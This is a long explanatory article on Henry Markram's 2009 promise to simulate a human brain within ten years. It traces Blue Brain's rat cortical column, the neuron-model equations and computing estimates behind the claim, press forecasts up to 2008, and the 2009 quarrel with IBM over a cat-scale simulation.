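# The promise to simulate a human brain within ten years: Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

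## What it means to simulate a brain

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss institute EPFL in Lausanne, said at a TED conference that it was possible to build a brain in a computer within ten years. The idea grew into the Human Brain Project, a research programme that the European Commission announced with a budget of about one billion euros. The project ran from October 2013 to September 2023 and did not produce a simulated human brain.

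How far the promise fell short depends on what counts as a simulated brain, and people on all sides of the dispute have used the phrase to mean quite different things. Telling these meanings apart requires a little knowledge of brains and of the ways a computer can model them.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. Its branches, the dendrites, collect input from other neurons, and one long fibre, the axon, carries its output away. The cell holds a voltage across its outer membrane by letting charged atoms in and out through molecular gates called ion channels. When input pushes the voltage past a threshold, the channels open in a fast sequence, and the voltage rises sharply and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it releases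 a chemical that raises or lowers the voltage of the cell on the far side. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and think it underlies learning and memory.

Most papers estimate that a human brain has 86 billion neurons, a figure from a 2009 study of four men's brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) showed that a sample of four only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, found about 67 billion. Simulation projects have generally worked with 86 to 89 billion, and the difference does not affect the story of the ten-year promise. The number of synapses is even harder to estimate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, gives a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the usual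 working figure is the lowest, 100 trillion. A rat, the animal Markram's laboratory worked on, has about 200 million neurons, or one for every 430 in a human.

### How much detail a model can have

Every computer model of a neuron leaves things out, and the choice of what to leave out largely fixes its price. The cheapest kind in common use is the point neuron, which ignores the cell's shape. In the version known as leaky integrate-and-fire, the computer tracks a single number, the voltage u, by the rule

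τ du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R·I(t)

Here I(t) is the input current from other neurons, R sets how strongly that current changes the voltage u, u₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks back to rest. When u reaches a threshold, the program registers a spike, resets u, and passes the spike to the neurons downstream. The rule has no terms for ion channels or dendrites.

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a more physical description, based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid. Their equations track the sodium and potassium channels separately, so they reproduce the shape of a real spike as well as its timing. A detailed neuron model divides a cell into many small compartments, applies equations of this kind to each one, and adds terms for the current between neighbouring compartments. It can therefore capture effects that a point neuron cannot, such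 as a dendrite that responds strongly only when two inputs arrive together.

Molecular dynamics programs simulate a finer level than compartments, computing the motion of each atom in, say, one ion channel. Typical runs cover a few billionths of a second and the longest reach a few millionths, while a channel can take thousandths of a second or more to function. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is currently unrealistic to simulate even one whole neuron this way for a useful length of time.

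The table below multiplies their operation counts per neuron by 86 billion neurons, for a simulation that runs in real time. A petaflop machine performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second and an exaflop machine 10¹⁸. The last row assumes 300 compartments per cell, an illustrative number (Blue Brain, Markram's project at EPFL, used hundreds).

| Model | Operations per neuron per simulated millisecond | 86 billion neurons in real time |
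|---|---|---|
| Point neuron (leaky integrate-and-fire) | 4 to 40 | about 0.3 to 3 petaflops |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | a few hundred to over 1,000 | roughly 20 to 100 petaflops |
| Detailed neuron, 300 compartments | roughly 60,000 to 350,000 | roughly 5 to 30 exaflops |

These totals leave out the synapses, which often need more computation than the neurons. For comparison, El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reaches about 1.7 exaflops. The totals also leave out memory, which comes to 400 terabytes for 100 trillion synapses at four bytes each. A computer too slow to run the model in real time can still run it if the model fits in its memory, but each simulated second then takes minutes or hours.

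The amount of computation climbs so steeply because the increases multiply. A more detailed model divides each cell into more pieces, has more quantities to update in each piece, and often needs shorter time steps. Somebody also has to measure a value for every added quantity. Erin McKiernan, who builds models of single neurons, made this point in National Geographic's 2013 article *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?*, saying that for many neurons, researchers do not understand well which ion channels the cell has or how they work together.

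Nobody knows how much detail a brain simulation needs. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, drew up a roadmap for copying a human brain into a computer. They estimated that this would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Some researchers think that two to five compartments per neuron would be enough in many situations, which would put the computing power needed near the low end of that range, but this is a guess that no experiment has settled.

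### Four readings of "simulating a human brain"

The phrase has carried at least four meanings.

1. Running a network with as many units as a human brain.
2. Running a network whose cells and wiring match measured biology.
3. Running a network that behaves like a brain.
4. Running a network that has a mind.

Reading 1 is easy to check by counting. A whole-brain simulation is a computer model that represents every neuron of a brain and runs their activity forward in time at some stated level of detail, so a whole-brain simulation of a human brain meets Reading 1 by definition.

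A simulation can match brain anatomy at different levels of detail, from the average number of cells in each region to every synapse of one particular brain. Matching every synapse requires a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and no one has a connectome of a human brain.

Under reading 3, a simulation is judged by its results. A modest test is whether the model predicts recordings from a living brain. One existing benchmark, for zebrafish larvae, gives a model ten seconds of recorded brain activity and scores its forecast of the next thirty seconds. A more demanding test is whether the model, given a body and surroundings, acts as the animal would.

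Reading 4 covers thought, understanding and, on some views, conscious experience, and there is no agreed test for it. A whole-brain emulation is a simulation faithful enough to reproduce the behaviour and mental abilities of the brain it copies, so it has to satisfy reading 3 and at least the part of reading 4 that concerns abilities. Zanichelli and colleagues define emulation slightly differently, requiring it to produce its outputs through the same internal causes as the original, however well or badly it performs.

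A simulation can satisfy reading 1 without satisfying reading 3. Suppose someone took a perfect model of a human brain and randomly rewired all its connections, keeping their number the same. The model would still have 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so it would satisfy reading 1, but a person with a brain wired that way could not breathe.

The largest recent simulation falls between the perfect model and the scrambled one. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The number of neurons in each small block of brain and the strength of the links between blocks come from brain scans, which counts toward reading 2. Below that scale, the program draws individual connections from probability distributions, and it can discard them and redraw the same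 ones from a stored random seed each time a neuron fires. The connections never change, so the network cannot learn, and random background input replaces the senses. The paper shows the firing of 5,638 neurons in one region, in a normal version and an epileptic one. The computing is impressive, but the simulation produces no behaviour to compare with a person's.

Two models presented in November 2012 show that a simulation with far fewer neurons can do more. IBM's had 530 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, but by National Geographic's account it did "not very much". Spaun, unveiled by Chris Eliasmith, a neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, had 2.5 million neurons, about 200,000 times fewer. Eliasmith's group had arranged them according to what researchers know about the brain's structure and what its parts do. Spaun could recognise and copy lists of numbers, do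 simple arithmetic and solve basic reasoning problems. It also made some of the mistakes people make, such as remembering the start and end of a list better than the middle.

Confusion between readings 1 and 2 had already caused a public quarrel. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, with 1.6 billion neurons according to *CORTEX* (2024), a later paper on large simulations. Markram wrote to IBM and called it a hoax. Modha's neurons consisted of a cell body with simplified spikes, whereas Markram's had branching dendrites and a full range of ion channels. Modha had, in effect, claimed reading 1, and Markram judged him by reading 2. Neither group's simulation met reading 3. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* pointed out at the time that both looked more like sleep rhythms or epilepsy than like a cat,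 because they had no sensory input or motor output.

It is less clear whether reading 2 leads to reading 3. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. Decades later, nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung wrote in a book excerpt that Scientific American published as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. The connectome did not show which synapses excite and which inhibit, and there were no good models of the worm's neurons.

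Newer work is more encouraging. The review *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a detailed model of the worm's movement circuit inside a simulated body, and a model of a whole fruit fly brain with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The fly model has predicted how real neurons respond in feeding and grooming. It uses point neurons and wiring from a measured connectome, so for these behaviours accurate wiring seems to have helped more than detailed neurons would. The success is narrow, though, and no one has yet simulated a fly brain in which all the neurons show the activity they have when the animal is doing nothing in particular.

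Markram's position moved between the readings. Many who heard his 2009 talk took it as a promise of a machine that would think or speak, and in 2013 he accepted part of the blame for that. "We're not trying to make a machine behave like a human," he told National Geographic, explaining that the aim was to organise the data. This aim includes reading 2 but not readings 3 and 4.

### Copying without a theory

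The hope that brain simulation would lead to general intelligence, meaning a machine that can handle the whole range of mental tasks that people can, starts from the fact that the human brain is the one system we know to have this ability. The brain is a physical object with a finite number of parts. If somebody records those parts and their connections accurately enough and simulates them on a computer, the copy should do what the original does, for the same reasons, even if nobody knows what those reasons are. On this view, building general intelligence requires accurate measurement and enough computing power, but doesn't require a theory of intelligence first.

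Seung's excerpt describes simulating a brain from a catalogue of neuron types, a working model of each type, and a connectome showing how the neurons connect. He compares the brain to a radio. Electronic devices contain only a few types of part, so a radio's wiring diagram determines much of what it does. The human brain has far fewer types of neuron than neurons, so it might be similar enough for this method to work.

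The argument was attractive partly because it seemed to yield dates. Progress towards a theory of intelligence is hard to measure, but the speed of supercomputers had risen fairly steadily for decades and could be extrapolated. Modha did this and predicted that the largest supercomputer would simulate the basic elements of a human brain in real time by 2019, the year implied by Markram's promise. But this extrapolation only forecasts reading 1. The argument for general intelligence needs reading 2, at whatever level of detail turns out to matter, and the speed of computers can't be used to predict when the necessary measurements will exist.

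The weak point is the phrase "accurately enough". No foreseeable computer could simulate every atom, so the builders of a simulation have to leave things out and know which omissions are safe. Details that might matter include the brain's non-neuronal cells, hormones, and transmitter molecules that drift away from one synapse and act on a distant neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of necessary details a central, unresolved question. The argument therefore still requires a theory of which details matter, even if it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. The former may well be easier to find, since researchers can test it on a worm or a fly before anyone attempts a human.

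Other critics accepted that a simulated brain might work but doubted that it would be useful. One objection was that a very good simulation would be about as hard to understand as the brain itself. Eugene Izhikevich, who had helped to build a model with 100 billion neurons, expected in 2013 that other technologies would do everything a brain can do, faster and better, before any simulation could.

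Markram planned to measure a sample of the brain, work out the rules by which brains are put together, and use those rules to fill in the rest, starting with a small piece of a rat's brain. He never proposed an exact copy, and he regarded a complete map of every molecule, cell and connection as unfeasible, partly because of its cost.

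## Blue Brain and the rat cortical column, 2005–2008

In June 2005, EPFL and IBM signed the agreement that launched Blue Brain and gave Markram a computer for his plan to rebuild a piece of rat brain. He told the Taipei Times (2005) that he had first raised the idea about four years earlier, when IBM was only starting to design its Blue Gene supercomputers and his own laboratory wasn't ready either. The Blue Gene in Lausanne had 8,192 processors and a peak speed of 22.4 trillion operations a second (22.8 trillion in most accounts).

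The first target was one cortical column, a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre wide. Markram considered it the repeating unit of the cortex and estimated that it contained about 10,000 neurons in a young rat.

### The recordings behind the model

Markram had trained under Bert Sakmann, who shared a Nobel Prize for the patch clamp, a technique for recording the currents through a neuron's membrane by pressing a very fine glass pipette against it. Markram's group recorded from several neighbouring neurons at once. By making one cell fire and watching the others, they could tell which cells it connected to, how strongly, and how the connections changed when it fired repeatedly. They also traced the cells' branches in three dimensions. Markram (2006), in the Nature Reviews Neuroscience article *The Blue Brain Project*, described ten years of this work on thousands of neurons. Graham-Rowe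 (2007), in a news report with the same title, described fifteen years of data, including data on gene activity and ion channels.

Most of the recordings came from the part of the cortex that handles touch, in rats about two weeks old. Markram chose these animals because brain tissue is easiest to see under the microscope at that age, mouse neurons are too small for recordings from their dendrites, and the work needed far more brain slices than anyone could reasonably take from cats or monkeys. He expected the result to carry over to other cases because columns look so alike, and he planned to "mature" the young rat's column into an adult one and "evolve" it into those of other species. But in 2008 neuroscientists were still debating the size and location of functional columns, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*.

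### What Markram wrote in 2006

The Nature Reviews Neuroscience article is the best record of the project's original aims. Markram wanted to simulate mammalian brains with high biological accuracy and, ultimately, to study how biological intelligence emerges. He also listed nearer-term uses, such as combining scattered data, finding the weak points of brain circuits and testing treatments. His team planned to build the template column, then open its software to researchers everywhere, who would build other regions and add them to a shared model of the brain.

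Markram began his argument about intelligence with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second using if–then rules, and he suggested that most artificial intelligence worked in essentially the same way, even when the program learned its own rules. He called this "linear intelligence". He argued that new qualities appear at each level of biology, as molecules have properties that atoms lack. He thought interactions between neurons might produce further new qualities, and that a sufficiently accurate model could reproduce them.

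This is a conjecture, and Markram presented it as an open question in the main text. In a side box, however, he wrote that Blue Brain's design allowed a fundamentally different form of intelligence to emerge. He gave no mechanism by which more biological detail would produce it. He rejected networks of point neurons because there are always many ways to engineer a function, so a simple network that performs a task doesn't show how the brain performs it. That is a good reason to want detail for understanding the brain, but it is little evidence that a machine needs the detail to be intelligent.

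Markram thought a highly accurate column was possible within two years and a detailed model of the whole neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, within five. A cellular model of "the entire brain" would "probably take the next decade". He did not specify the species there, but went on to say that detailed models of mammalian brains, including the human one, were likely in the near future. He added that being wrong by a decade or two would hardly matter on the scale of human civilisation.

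He estimated that simulating a human brain at the column's level of detail would take about a million times more computing power. He thought better software could cut this by a factor of 100 to 1,000, reprogrammable chips by up to another 100, and custom chips by 10 to 100 more. These factors multiply to between 100,000 and 10 million, and he concluded that existing technology could in principle be enough. That conclusion depends on achieving every saving in full, including those from chips that nobody had yet built for the purpose.

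He was more cautious still in a lecture at Boston University in May 2006, where he said that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime" (Fitzgerald 2006, *Mind over matter*). So the ten-year figure was already there in 2006, but with great uncertainty, and the article did not promise a machine that would talk.

### How the detailed neuron model works

The modeller begins with the traced shape of a real neuron and cuts its branches into compartments, each small enough to have roughly one voltage throughout. Wilfrid Rall had worked out the theory for this decades earlier. According to the review *The long journey to a Systems Biology of neuronal function*, his approach treats each piece of dendrite as a simple electrical circuit and joins the circuits in series. For a compartment with one neighbour on each side, the voltage V follows

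C dV/dt = g(V_left − V) + g(V_right − V) − I_channels − I_synapses

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and g is how easily current flows along the branch. The first two terms pull the compartment's voltage towards its neighbours' voltages, and the last two are the currents through its ion channels and synapses.

The channel currents come from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. For sodium, the current is

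I_Na = G · m³ · h · (V − E)

where G is the conductance with every sodium channel open and E is the voltage at which sodium stops flowing. The quantities m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe gates in the channel. A channel conducts only when three m gates and one h gate are open, hence m³h. Each gate opens and closes at rates that depend on the voltage, so for m

dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m

and h follows an equation of the same form with its own rates.

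With the constants from the squid axon, about 0.01% of the sodium channels are open at a resting voltage of −65 millivolts. If an experimenter suddenly holds the membrane at −20 millivolts, the fast m gates open and the open fraction climbs to about 15% within a millisecond. The slower h gates then shut, and the open fraction drops below 1%. In a freely firing cell, the incoming sodium raises the voltage further, which opens more channels, and this feedback produces the steep rise of a spike. Potassium channels open a little later and bring the voltage down. A cortical neuron has many more channel types than the squid axon, and the model needs a current for each.

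These equations leave G unknown for every channel type in every part of the cell, so the modeller has to fit it. An experimenter injects steps of current into a living neuron and records the spikes. A program then guesses a set of values, simulates the same experiment, compares the number, timing and shape of the spikes with the recording, and adjusts the guess until they match well. Markram was preparing software to fit all the neurons in the column in one day on Blue Gene, a job he estimated would otherwise take about 10,000 days. In October 2007 the team published a fitting method with several objectives, so each set of values had to match more than one feature of the recordings.

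Critics complained that a model with so many adjustable numbers could produce any result its makers wanted. Felix Schürmann, Blue Brain's project manager, replied that experiments constrained the numbers tightly (Lehrer 2008, *Out of the Blue*, Seed magazine). Recordings do rule out most combinations, but quite different mixtures of channels can produce nearly the same spikes, so a good fit doesn't show that the model has the right channels.

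The published data on channels were also a problem. Laboratories had used inconsistent methods and reported contradictory results, so the first attempts failed. The team engineered hamster cells to carry one channel type each and set a robot to patch them around the clock. The robot succeeded about half the time and collected roughly ten times as much data as a good technician. Markram told Lehrer that it had redone thirty years of research in six months.

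The last stage joins the cells. Software placed the model neurons in a virtual cylinder, layer by layer, and looked for every point where one cell's axon touched another's dendrite. It shifted and rotated the cells until the pattern of touches matched measured statistics, then turned some of the touches into synapses, using the measured probability that two types of cell connect. According to Markram, this search took more computing than running the column did. When a spike reaches a synapse, after a delay that depends on distance, it adds a current to the receiving compartment:

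I_syn = g_syn(t) · (V − E_syn)

The conductance g_syn rises quickly and then fades, and E_syn determines whether the synapse excites or inhibits. Recordings provided the size of g_syn, the chance that a spike releases any transmitter, and how this chance changes when spikes come close together. Nobody had measured the column's millions of synapses individually, so the team reconstructed the wiring of a typical column statistically. It developed this approach much further and published it in full in 2015.

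### What one neuron costs

Lehrer reported that Blue Brain divided each neuron into about 400 compartments. Suppose that the program advances in steps of 25 microseconds, which makes 40,000 steps for each simulated second, and that each compartment needs about 100 operations per step. Then one neuron costs

400 × 40,000 × 100 = 1.6 billion operations per simulated second.

A later figure from Markram supports this estimate. He told Scientific American (2015) that a newer model of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons, ran a billion calculations every 25 microseconds. That comes to 40 trillion per simulated second, or 1.3 billion per neuron. Both estimates are several times higher than the figures for a detailed neuron in the previous section's table, mainly because the time steps here are shorter.

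Blue Brain's machine could perform at most 22.8 trillion operations a second, or about 2.3 billion for each of 10,000 neurons. Simulating a neuron in real time would use an estimated 70% of that share before counting synapses. The column's 30 million synapses work out to about 3,000 per neuron. At ten operations per synapse per time step, they would add another 1.2 billion operations a second for each neuron. That puts the total above the machine's peak, which real programs rarely get close to. So the column fitted on the machine but probably ran slower than real time. In 2006 Markram wrote only that better algorithms could bring it close to real time.

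Simulations take longer to run than operation counts would predict, because memory traffic and communication between processors slow them down a great deal. Kumbhar and colleagues later simulated about 800,000 neurons from a rat's hippocampus, with 700 compartments each, using an improved version of NEURON, the program that Blue Brain also used. One simulated second took 4.5 hours on 4,096 processor cores, according to *Enabling Large-Scale Simulations With the GENESIS Neuronal Simulator*. That is about 80 seconds of one core's time to simulate one neuron for one second.

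By this estimate, Markram's million-fold gap was too small for a simulation running in real time. At 1.6 billion operations a second per neuron, simulating 86 billion neurons would take about 140 exaflops, whereas a machine a million times as fast as Blue Brain's would reach 22 exaflops. His figure fits the assumption that Blue Brain's machine could run 100,000 detailed neurons, the maximum he gave for it. Running that many in real time would take seven times its peak speed, so a machine a million times as fast would simulate a human brain several times slower than real time.

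The 2008 column's 400 compartments per neuron fell short of the detail Markram had called for in 2006. He wrote then that accurately representing a neuron's branches takes tens of thousands of compartments, and that his software could handle 10,000. Using 10,000 compartments takes 25 times as much computation per neuron, or 40 billion operations a second.

### What the column did

Accounts differ on when the column first ran. In February 2006 Markram wrote that his team had already built and simulated a first version with 10,000 neurons. The Blue Brain Project dates its first column model to that summer and notes that the model used simplified neurons. On 26 November 2007 the project declared its first phase over, with an initial model of 10,000 neurons and about 30 million synapses.

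Lehrer wrote that the team stimulated the simulated column with electrical pulses that imitated the currents in a young rat's cortex, and that after a few pulses, groups of connected neurons began to fire in close synchrony. Markram said this was entirely spontaneous, meaning no one had programmed the pattern. Lehrer also wrote of dendrites reaching out to each other, but this is hard to reconcile with the method, since the software fixed the cells' shapes and positions before the simulation started.

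The team compared this activity with experiments on rat tissue. They gave the model an input, checked whether it responded as the real circuit had, and corrected it when it did not. Where they lacked data, they went back to the laboratory. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence that the model was accurate, because a model adjusted to match a set of experiments should match them. Predicting the result of a new experiment would have been a harder test.

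Synchrony is also weak evidence because simpler models can produce organised firing. Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman modelled the whole human cortex with much simpler neurons, and according to *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, their model produced spontaneous activity and several of the rhythms seen in human brains. Organised firing in the column therefore doesn't show that the added biological detail was right or necessary.

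The simulated column had no senses or muscles and was cut off from the rest of the brain, which supplies much of a real column's input. It also lacked blood vessels and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), which Markram hoped to add later. Communications of the ACM pointed out that the column responded to a jolt of current but had not recognised an image or performed a simple memory task. Blue Brain had made a serious attempt to match measured biology in a pinhead-sized piece of tissue, but it had no results on behaviour yet.

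Outside scientists were divided. Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, had called the project "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model. Christof Koch of Caltech considered the column evolutionary rather than revolutionary. According to *Rat Cortical Column Simulation Update* (2007), a blog post on the announcement, he also objected to the lack of peer-reviewed results so far and called talk of a human brain in ten years "ridiculous". Thomas Serre, then at MIT, thought the team might well succeed but doubted they would learn much, since it wasn't clear how the model's activity related to any brain function.

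### What the press reported by 2008

Newspapers and magazines had linked Blue Brain to the human brain from the start. *Mission to build a simulated brain begins* (Graham-Rowe, 2005), in New Scientist, described it as the first computer simulation of the entire human brain, down to the molecules, and said it might shed light on perception, memory and perhaps consciousness. Kurzweil Library's summary of the article, also titled *Mission to build a simulated brain begins* (2005), said the phase after the column would take at least a decade.

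The dates became firmer once the column ran. When the first phase ended, the researchers told Technology Review that a whole mammal brain could follow within three years and a human brain within the next decade, according to Kurzweil Library's *A Working Brain Model* (2007). Three months later, Lehrer reported that Markram expected a complete rat brain in about two years and a human brain in ten years or less. Markram planned to put the rat brain in a robot rat and was already talking to a Japanese company about the robot. Lehrer also quoted him as saying, "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us." When asked whether a properly built brain would be conscious of itself, Markram said that it would do everything.

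Lehrer resigned from The New Yorker in 2012 after inventing quotations in a book, so the quotations in his article may not be exact, but the forecasts match what others reported. According to the article, Markram also admitted that he did not know what would happen when the model grew, and said that a failure to produce consciousness would be just as interesting.

An IBM customer leaflet from November 2008, *École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne builds the first biologically accurate, functional model* (2008), went further than any of these. Its full title ended with "of the human brain", as though the work were under way, and the leaflet gave 2015 as the planned date.

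| Date | Source | Animal brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Kurzweil Library, on New Scientist | not given | at least a decade |
| February 2006 | Markram | neocortex within 5 years | "entire brain" in about a decade, perhaps a decade or two more |
| May 2006 | Fitzgerald | not given | perhaps not in our lifetime |
| November 2007 | Kurzweil Library, on Technology Review | whole mammal brain by 2010 | by 2017 |
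| March 2008 | Lehrer | rat brain by 2010 | by 2018 |
| November 2008 | IBM | not given | by 2015 |

Apart from IBM's date and the Boston lecture, the forecasts kept putting a simulated human brain about ten years away, and the later ones dropped the qualifications of 2006. The completed column is the obvious explanation for the new confidence. "Now we just have to scale it up," Markram told Lehrer, adding that only the computers were holding the team back. He estimated that simulating a human brain would require 500 petabytes of data and $3 billion of electricity a year. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that is a constant 3.4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. He was counting on the continued exponential growth of computing to reduce the bill.

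A bigger computer would only have allowed the team to run more copies of the column, without supplying models of the brain's other regions or the long fibres connecting them. Some of those regions, such as the cerebellum and the hippocampus, are built quite differently from the cortex. Markram's laboratory had spent ten to fifteen years measuring a tiny part of one region in one species at one age, and in 2006 he had looked to laboratories around the world to model the other regions.

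Under the 2008 timetable, a simulated rat brain was due in 2010, and it would have been the first real test of whether the method scaled. Markram made his promise at TED in July 2009, before that test was due.

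## The ten-year claim of 2009 and the roadmap behind it

Markram made his promise on 22 July 2009 in Oxford at TEDGlobal, a conference of short talks for a general audience. At the end of his talk, *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009), he said he hoped he had at least partly convinced his listeners that "it is not impossible to build a brain". "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and if the team succeeded, it would send TED a hologram in ten years to talk to the audience.

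Much of the press quoted a different sentence. The New England Skeptical Society's *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009) quoted him the next day as saying that it was "not impossible to build a human brain". Terry Sejnowski, who had once called Blue Brain "bound to fail", used the same version in Scientific American in April 2010.

The press was right that Markram meant a human brain, although his closing lines do not contain the word "human". He had opened the talk by saying that his team's mission was to build a "detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He said the work on rats was a proof of concept, which the team was now scaling up to reach the human brain. TED's profile of him mentioned a whole rat brain "soon", but in the talk he named no stage between the column and the human brain. His promise was therefore to simulate a human brain by July 2019.

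### What kind of brain the talk promised

The opening lines and most of the uses Markram listed fit reading 2 from the first section, a network whose cells and wiring match measured biology. Those uses include a working archive of neuroscience data that would reduce the need for animal experiments, and new treatments for mental disorders. The hologram suggests much more, because a model that talks to an audience would have to behave like a person (reading 3) and have the mental abilities needed for conversation, which belong to reading 4.

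He may have meant the hologram as a closing joke, but it matched what he told journalists. In 2008 he had told Lehrer that the computer would be talking in ten years. Four months after the TED talk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), he wanted a machine that would talk back to him and be conscious. He said it would search the internet by itself to become more real, "like a Pinocchio". So people had good reason to take the talk as a promise of a thinking machine, even though he said in 2013 that he was not trying to make a machine behave like a human.

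In the middle of the talk, Markram described a theory of perception in which the brain builds a version of the universe and projects it around us like a bubble. He said that simulation could test the idea. If the team stimulated the column with a picture of a rose, he argued, the rose had to be somewhere inside it. When they looked at the overall electrical activity instead of single neurons, they saw "electrical objects", which he said held all the information about whatever had stimulated the column. The next step was to translate these patterns into what the column perceived, so that a person could step inside its reality.

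This was a large claim based on little evidence. Any network whose activity depends on its input carries some information about that input, including networks that nobody would say can perceive. Markram also said the team had not trained the column to create any particular reality, and the column's cells came from the part of the rat's cortex that handles touch.

### The first reactions

Early sceptics mostly doubted that computers would be powerful enough. Markram had said in the talk that each neuron needed the power of a laptop, and The NESS based its estimate on that. Blue Brain's machine had about 10,000 processors for 10,000 neurons, so 100 billion neurons would need the equivalent of 10 million such machines. If processing power doubled every 18 months, supercomputers would take 36 years to become that powerful. The writer shared Markram's enthusiasm and hoped to be wrong, but thought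 ten years was "pushing it".

*Brain simulation*, a blog post from August 2009, raised a similar doubt on different grounds. The caption on a video about the project had said that a complete simulation might need a computer 20,000 times as powerful as any in existence, with 500 times the memory capacity of the internet. Computers were on course to become only about 1,000 times as powerful in ten years, so the blogger asked whether anyone else sensed a discrepancy.

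The second estimate holds up better. The fastest computers of 2009 ran at about one petaflop, so 20,000 times that is about 20 exaflops, close to the 22 exaflops implied by Markram's 2006 estimate. Supercomputers were also improving faster than the 18-month rule predicts, because their builders were adding more processors as well as using better ones. At a factor of 1,000 a decade, a 20,000-fold increase takes a little over 14 years. That would make the simulation possible in 2023, but only if computing power was the sole obstacle.

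Other coverage repeated the claim without checking it. New Atlas (2009) reported that a functional human brain would be possible within ten years and said the model would need 10,000 laptops, one for each neuron. Markram had given that number for a single rat column, and at one laptop per neuron a human brain would need 86 billion.

Sejnowski had become more hopeful since his first verdict. He wrote in 2010 that it was increasingly plausible that reverse-engineering the brain would bring a first wave of results within the decade, though he had in mind devices such as smarter cars as much as simulated brains. He expected the simulations due in 2019 to resemble, at best, a baby's brain, "or perhaps a psychotic one". Existing simulations lacked the cerebellum, which organises movement, the amygdala, which creates emotional states, and the spinal cord.

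### The quarrel over a cat's brain

By then Markram was in a public fight with Dharmendra Modha, who ran a competing project at IBM, Blue Brain's partner. The dispute had started with a mouse simulation that Modha (2007) described in February 2007. It had 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each and ran on an IBM Blue Gene with 4,096 processors. The wiring was synthetic, and one second of activity took ten seconds to compute when the neurons fired once a second on average. Modha called such simulators the linear accelerators of neuroscience.

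On 18 November 2009, at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon, his team presented a much larger simulation. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), in *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, reported simulating 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses on Dawn, a Blue Gene at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Each neuron was modelled as a single compartment. The simulation took 643 seconds to compute one second of activity if the average neuron fired once in that second, and proportionally longer if it fired more often. Modha (2009), in *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*, wrote that the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time.

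In IBM's simulation, each of Dawn's processors handled about 11,000 neurons, while Blue Brain used most of a processor for each neuron. IBM had about 16 bytes of memory per synapse. Markram's 2008 estimate of 500 petabytes for a human brain comes to about 5,000 bytes per synapse.

The IBM paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing. According to Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, Michel McCoy, who directed the supercomputing programme at Livermore, was pleased that the runs had used every node and all the memory, which helped to expose faults in the new machine.

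Markram wrote to Bernard Meyerson, IBM's chief technology officer, on 23 November and copied in many reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quoted his words "scam", "hoax" and "PR stunt", and he added that the simulation was not even close to an ant's brain. In the letter, part of which Scientific American printed in its excerpt from Sebastian Seung's book, Markram also reminded Meyerson that Meyerson had offered to string Modha up by the toes after the mouse announcement. Markram's scientific objection was that the simulation used point neurons, which he said left out 99.999% of the brain, according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009).

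Modha had not claimed that his program worked like a cat's brain. Before the announcement he had said that it was functionally less powerful than one, and he kept telling journalists that it was a "cat-SCALE simulation". His work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, which wanted electronics inspired by the brain. Knowing how to spread so many neurons over so many processors was useful for that purpose. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University who worked for a rival team in the same programme, told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't think other simulators could handle a machine that large.

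So Markram was right that the model revealed little about cats, and wrong to call it a fraud. The quarrel also weakened his own case. Seung pointed out that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain, and he asked how anyone could know that Markram wasn't a scammer too. Seung credited Blue Brain with much more realistic neurons but thought it lacked a well-defined criterion for success. A comparison with a real brain is useful only once a simulation is close to one, so until then nobody could tell whether the project was heading in the right direction.

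Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that Markram thought the neuron was the basic unit to model, but that it might be the ion channel or the synaptic spine, the tiny knob on a dendrite where many synapses sit. Without a theory of cognition, he said, nobody could tell. To find out, Sejnowski proposed that Markram and Modha compare their models directly and see how much function the simpler neurons lost.

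The dispute also committed Markram more firmly to simulating neurons in detail. Point neurons would have needed the least computing power to reach the size of a human brain by 2019, but he had now told IBM and the press that a network of them wasn't a brain.

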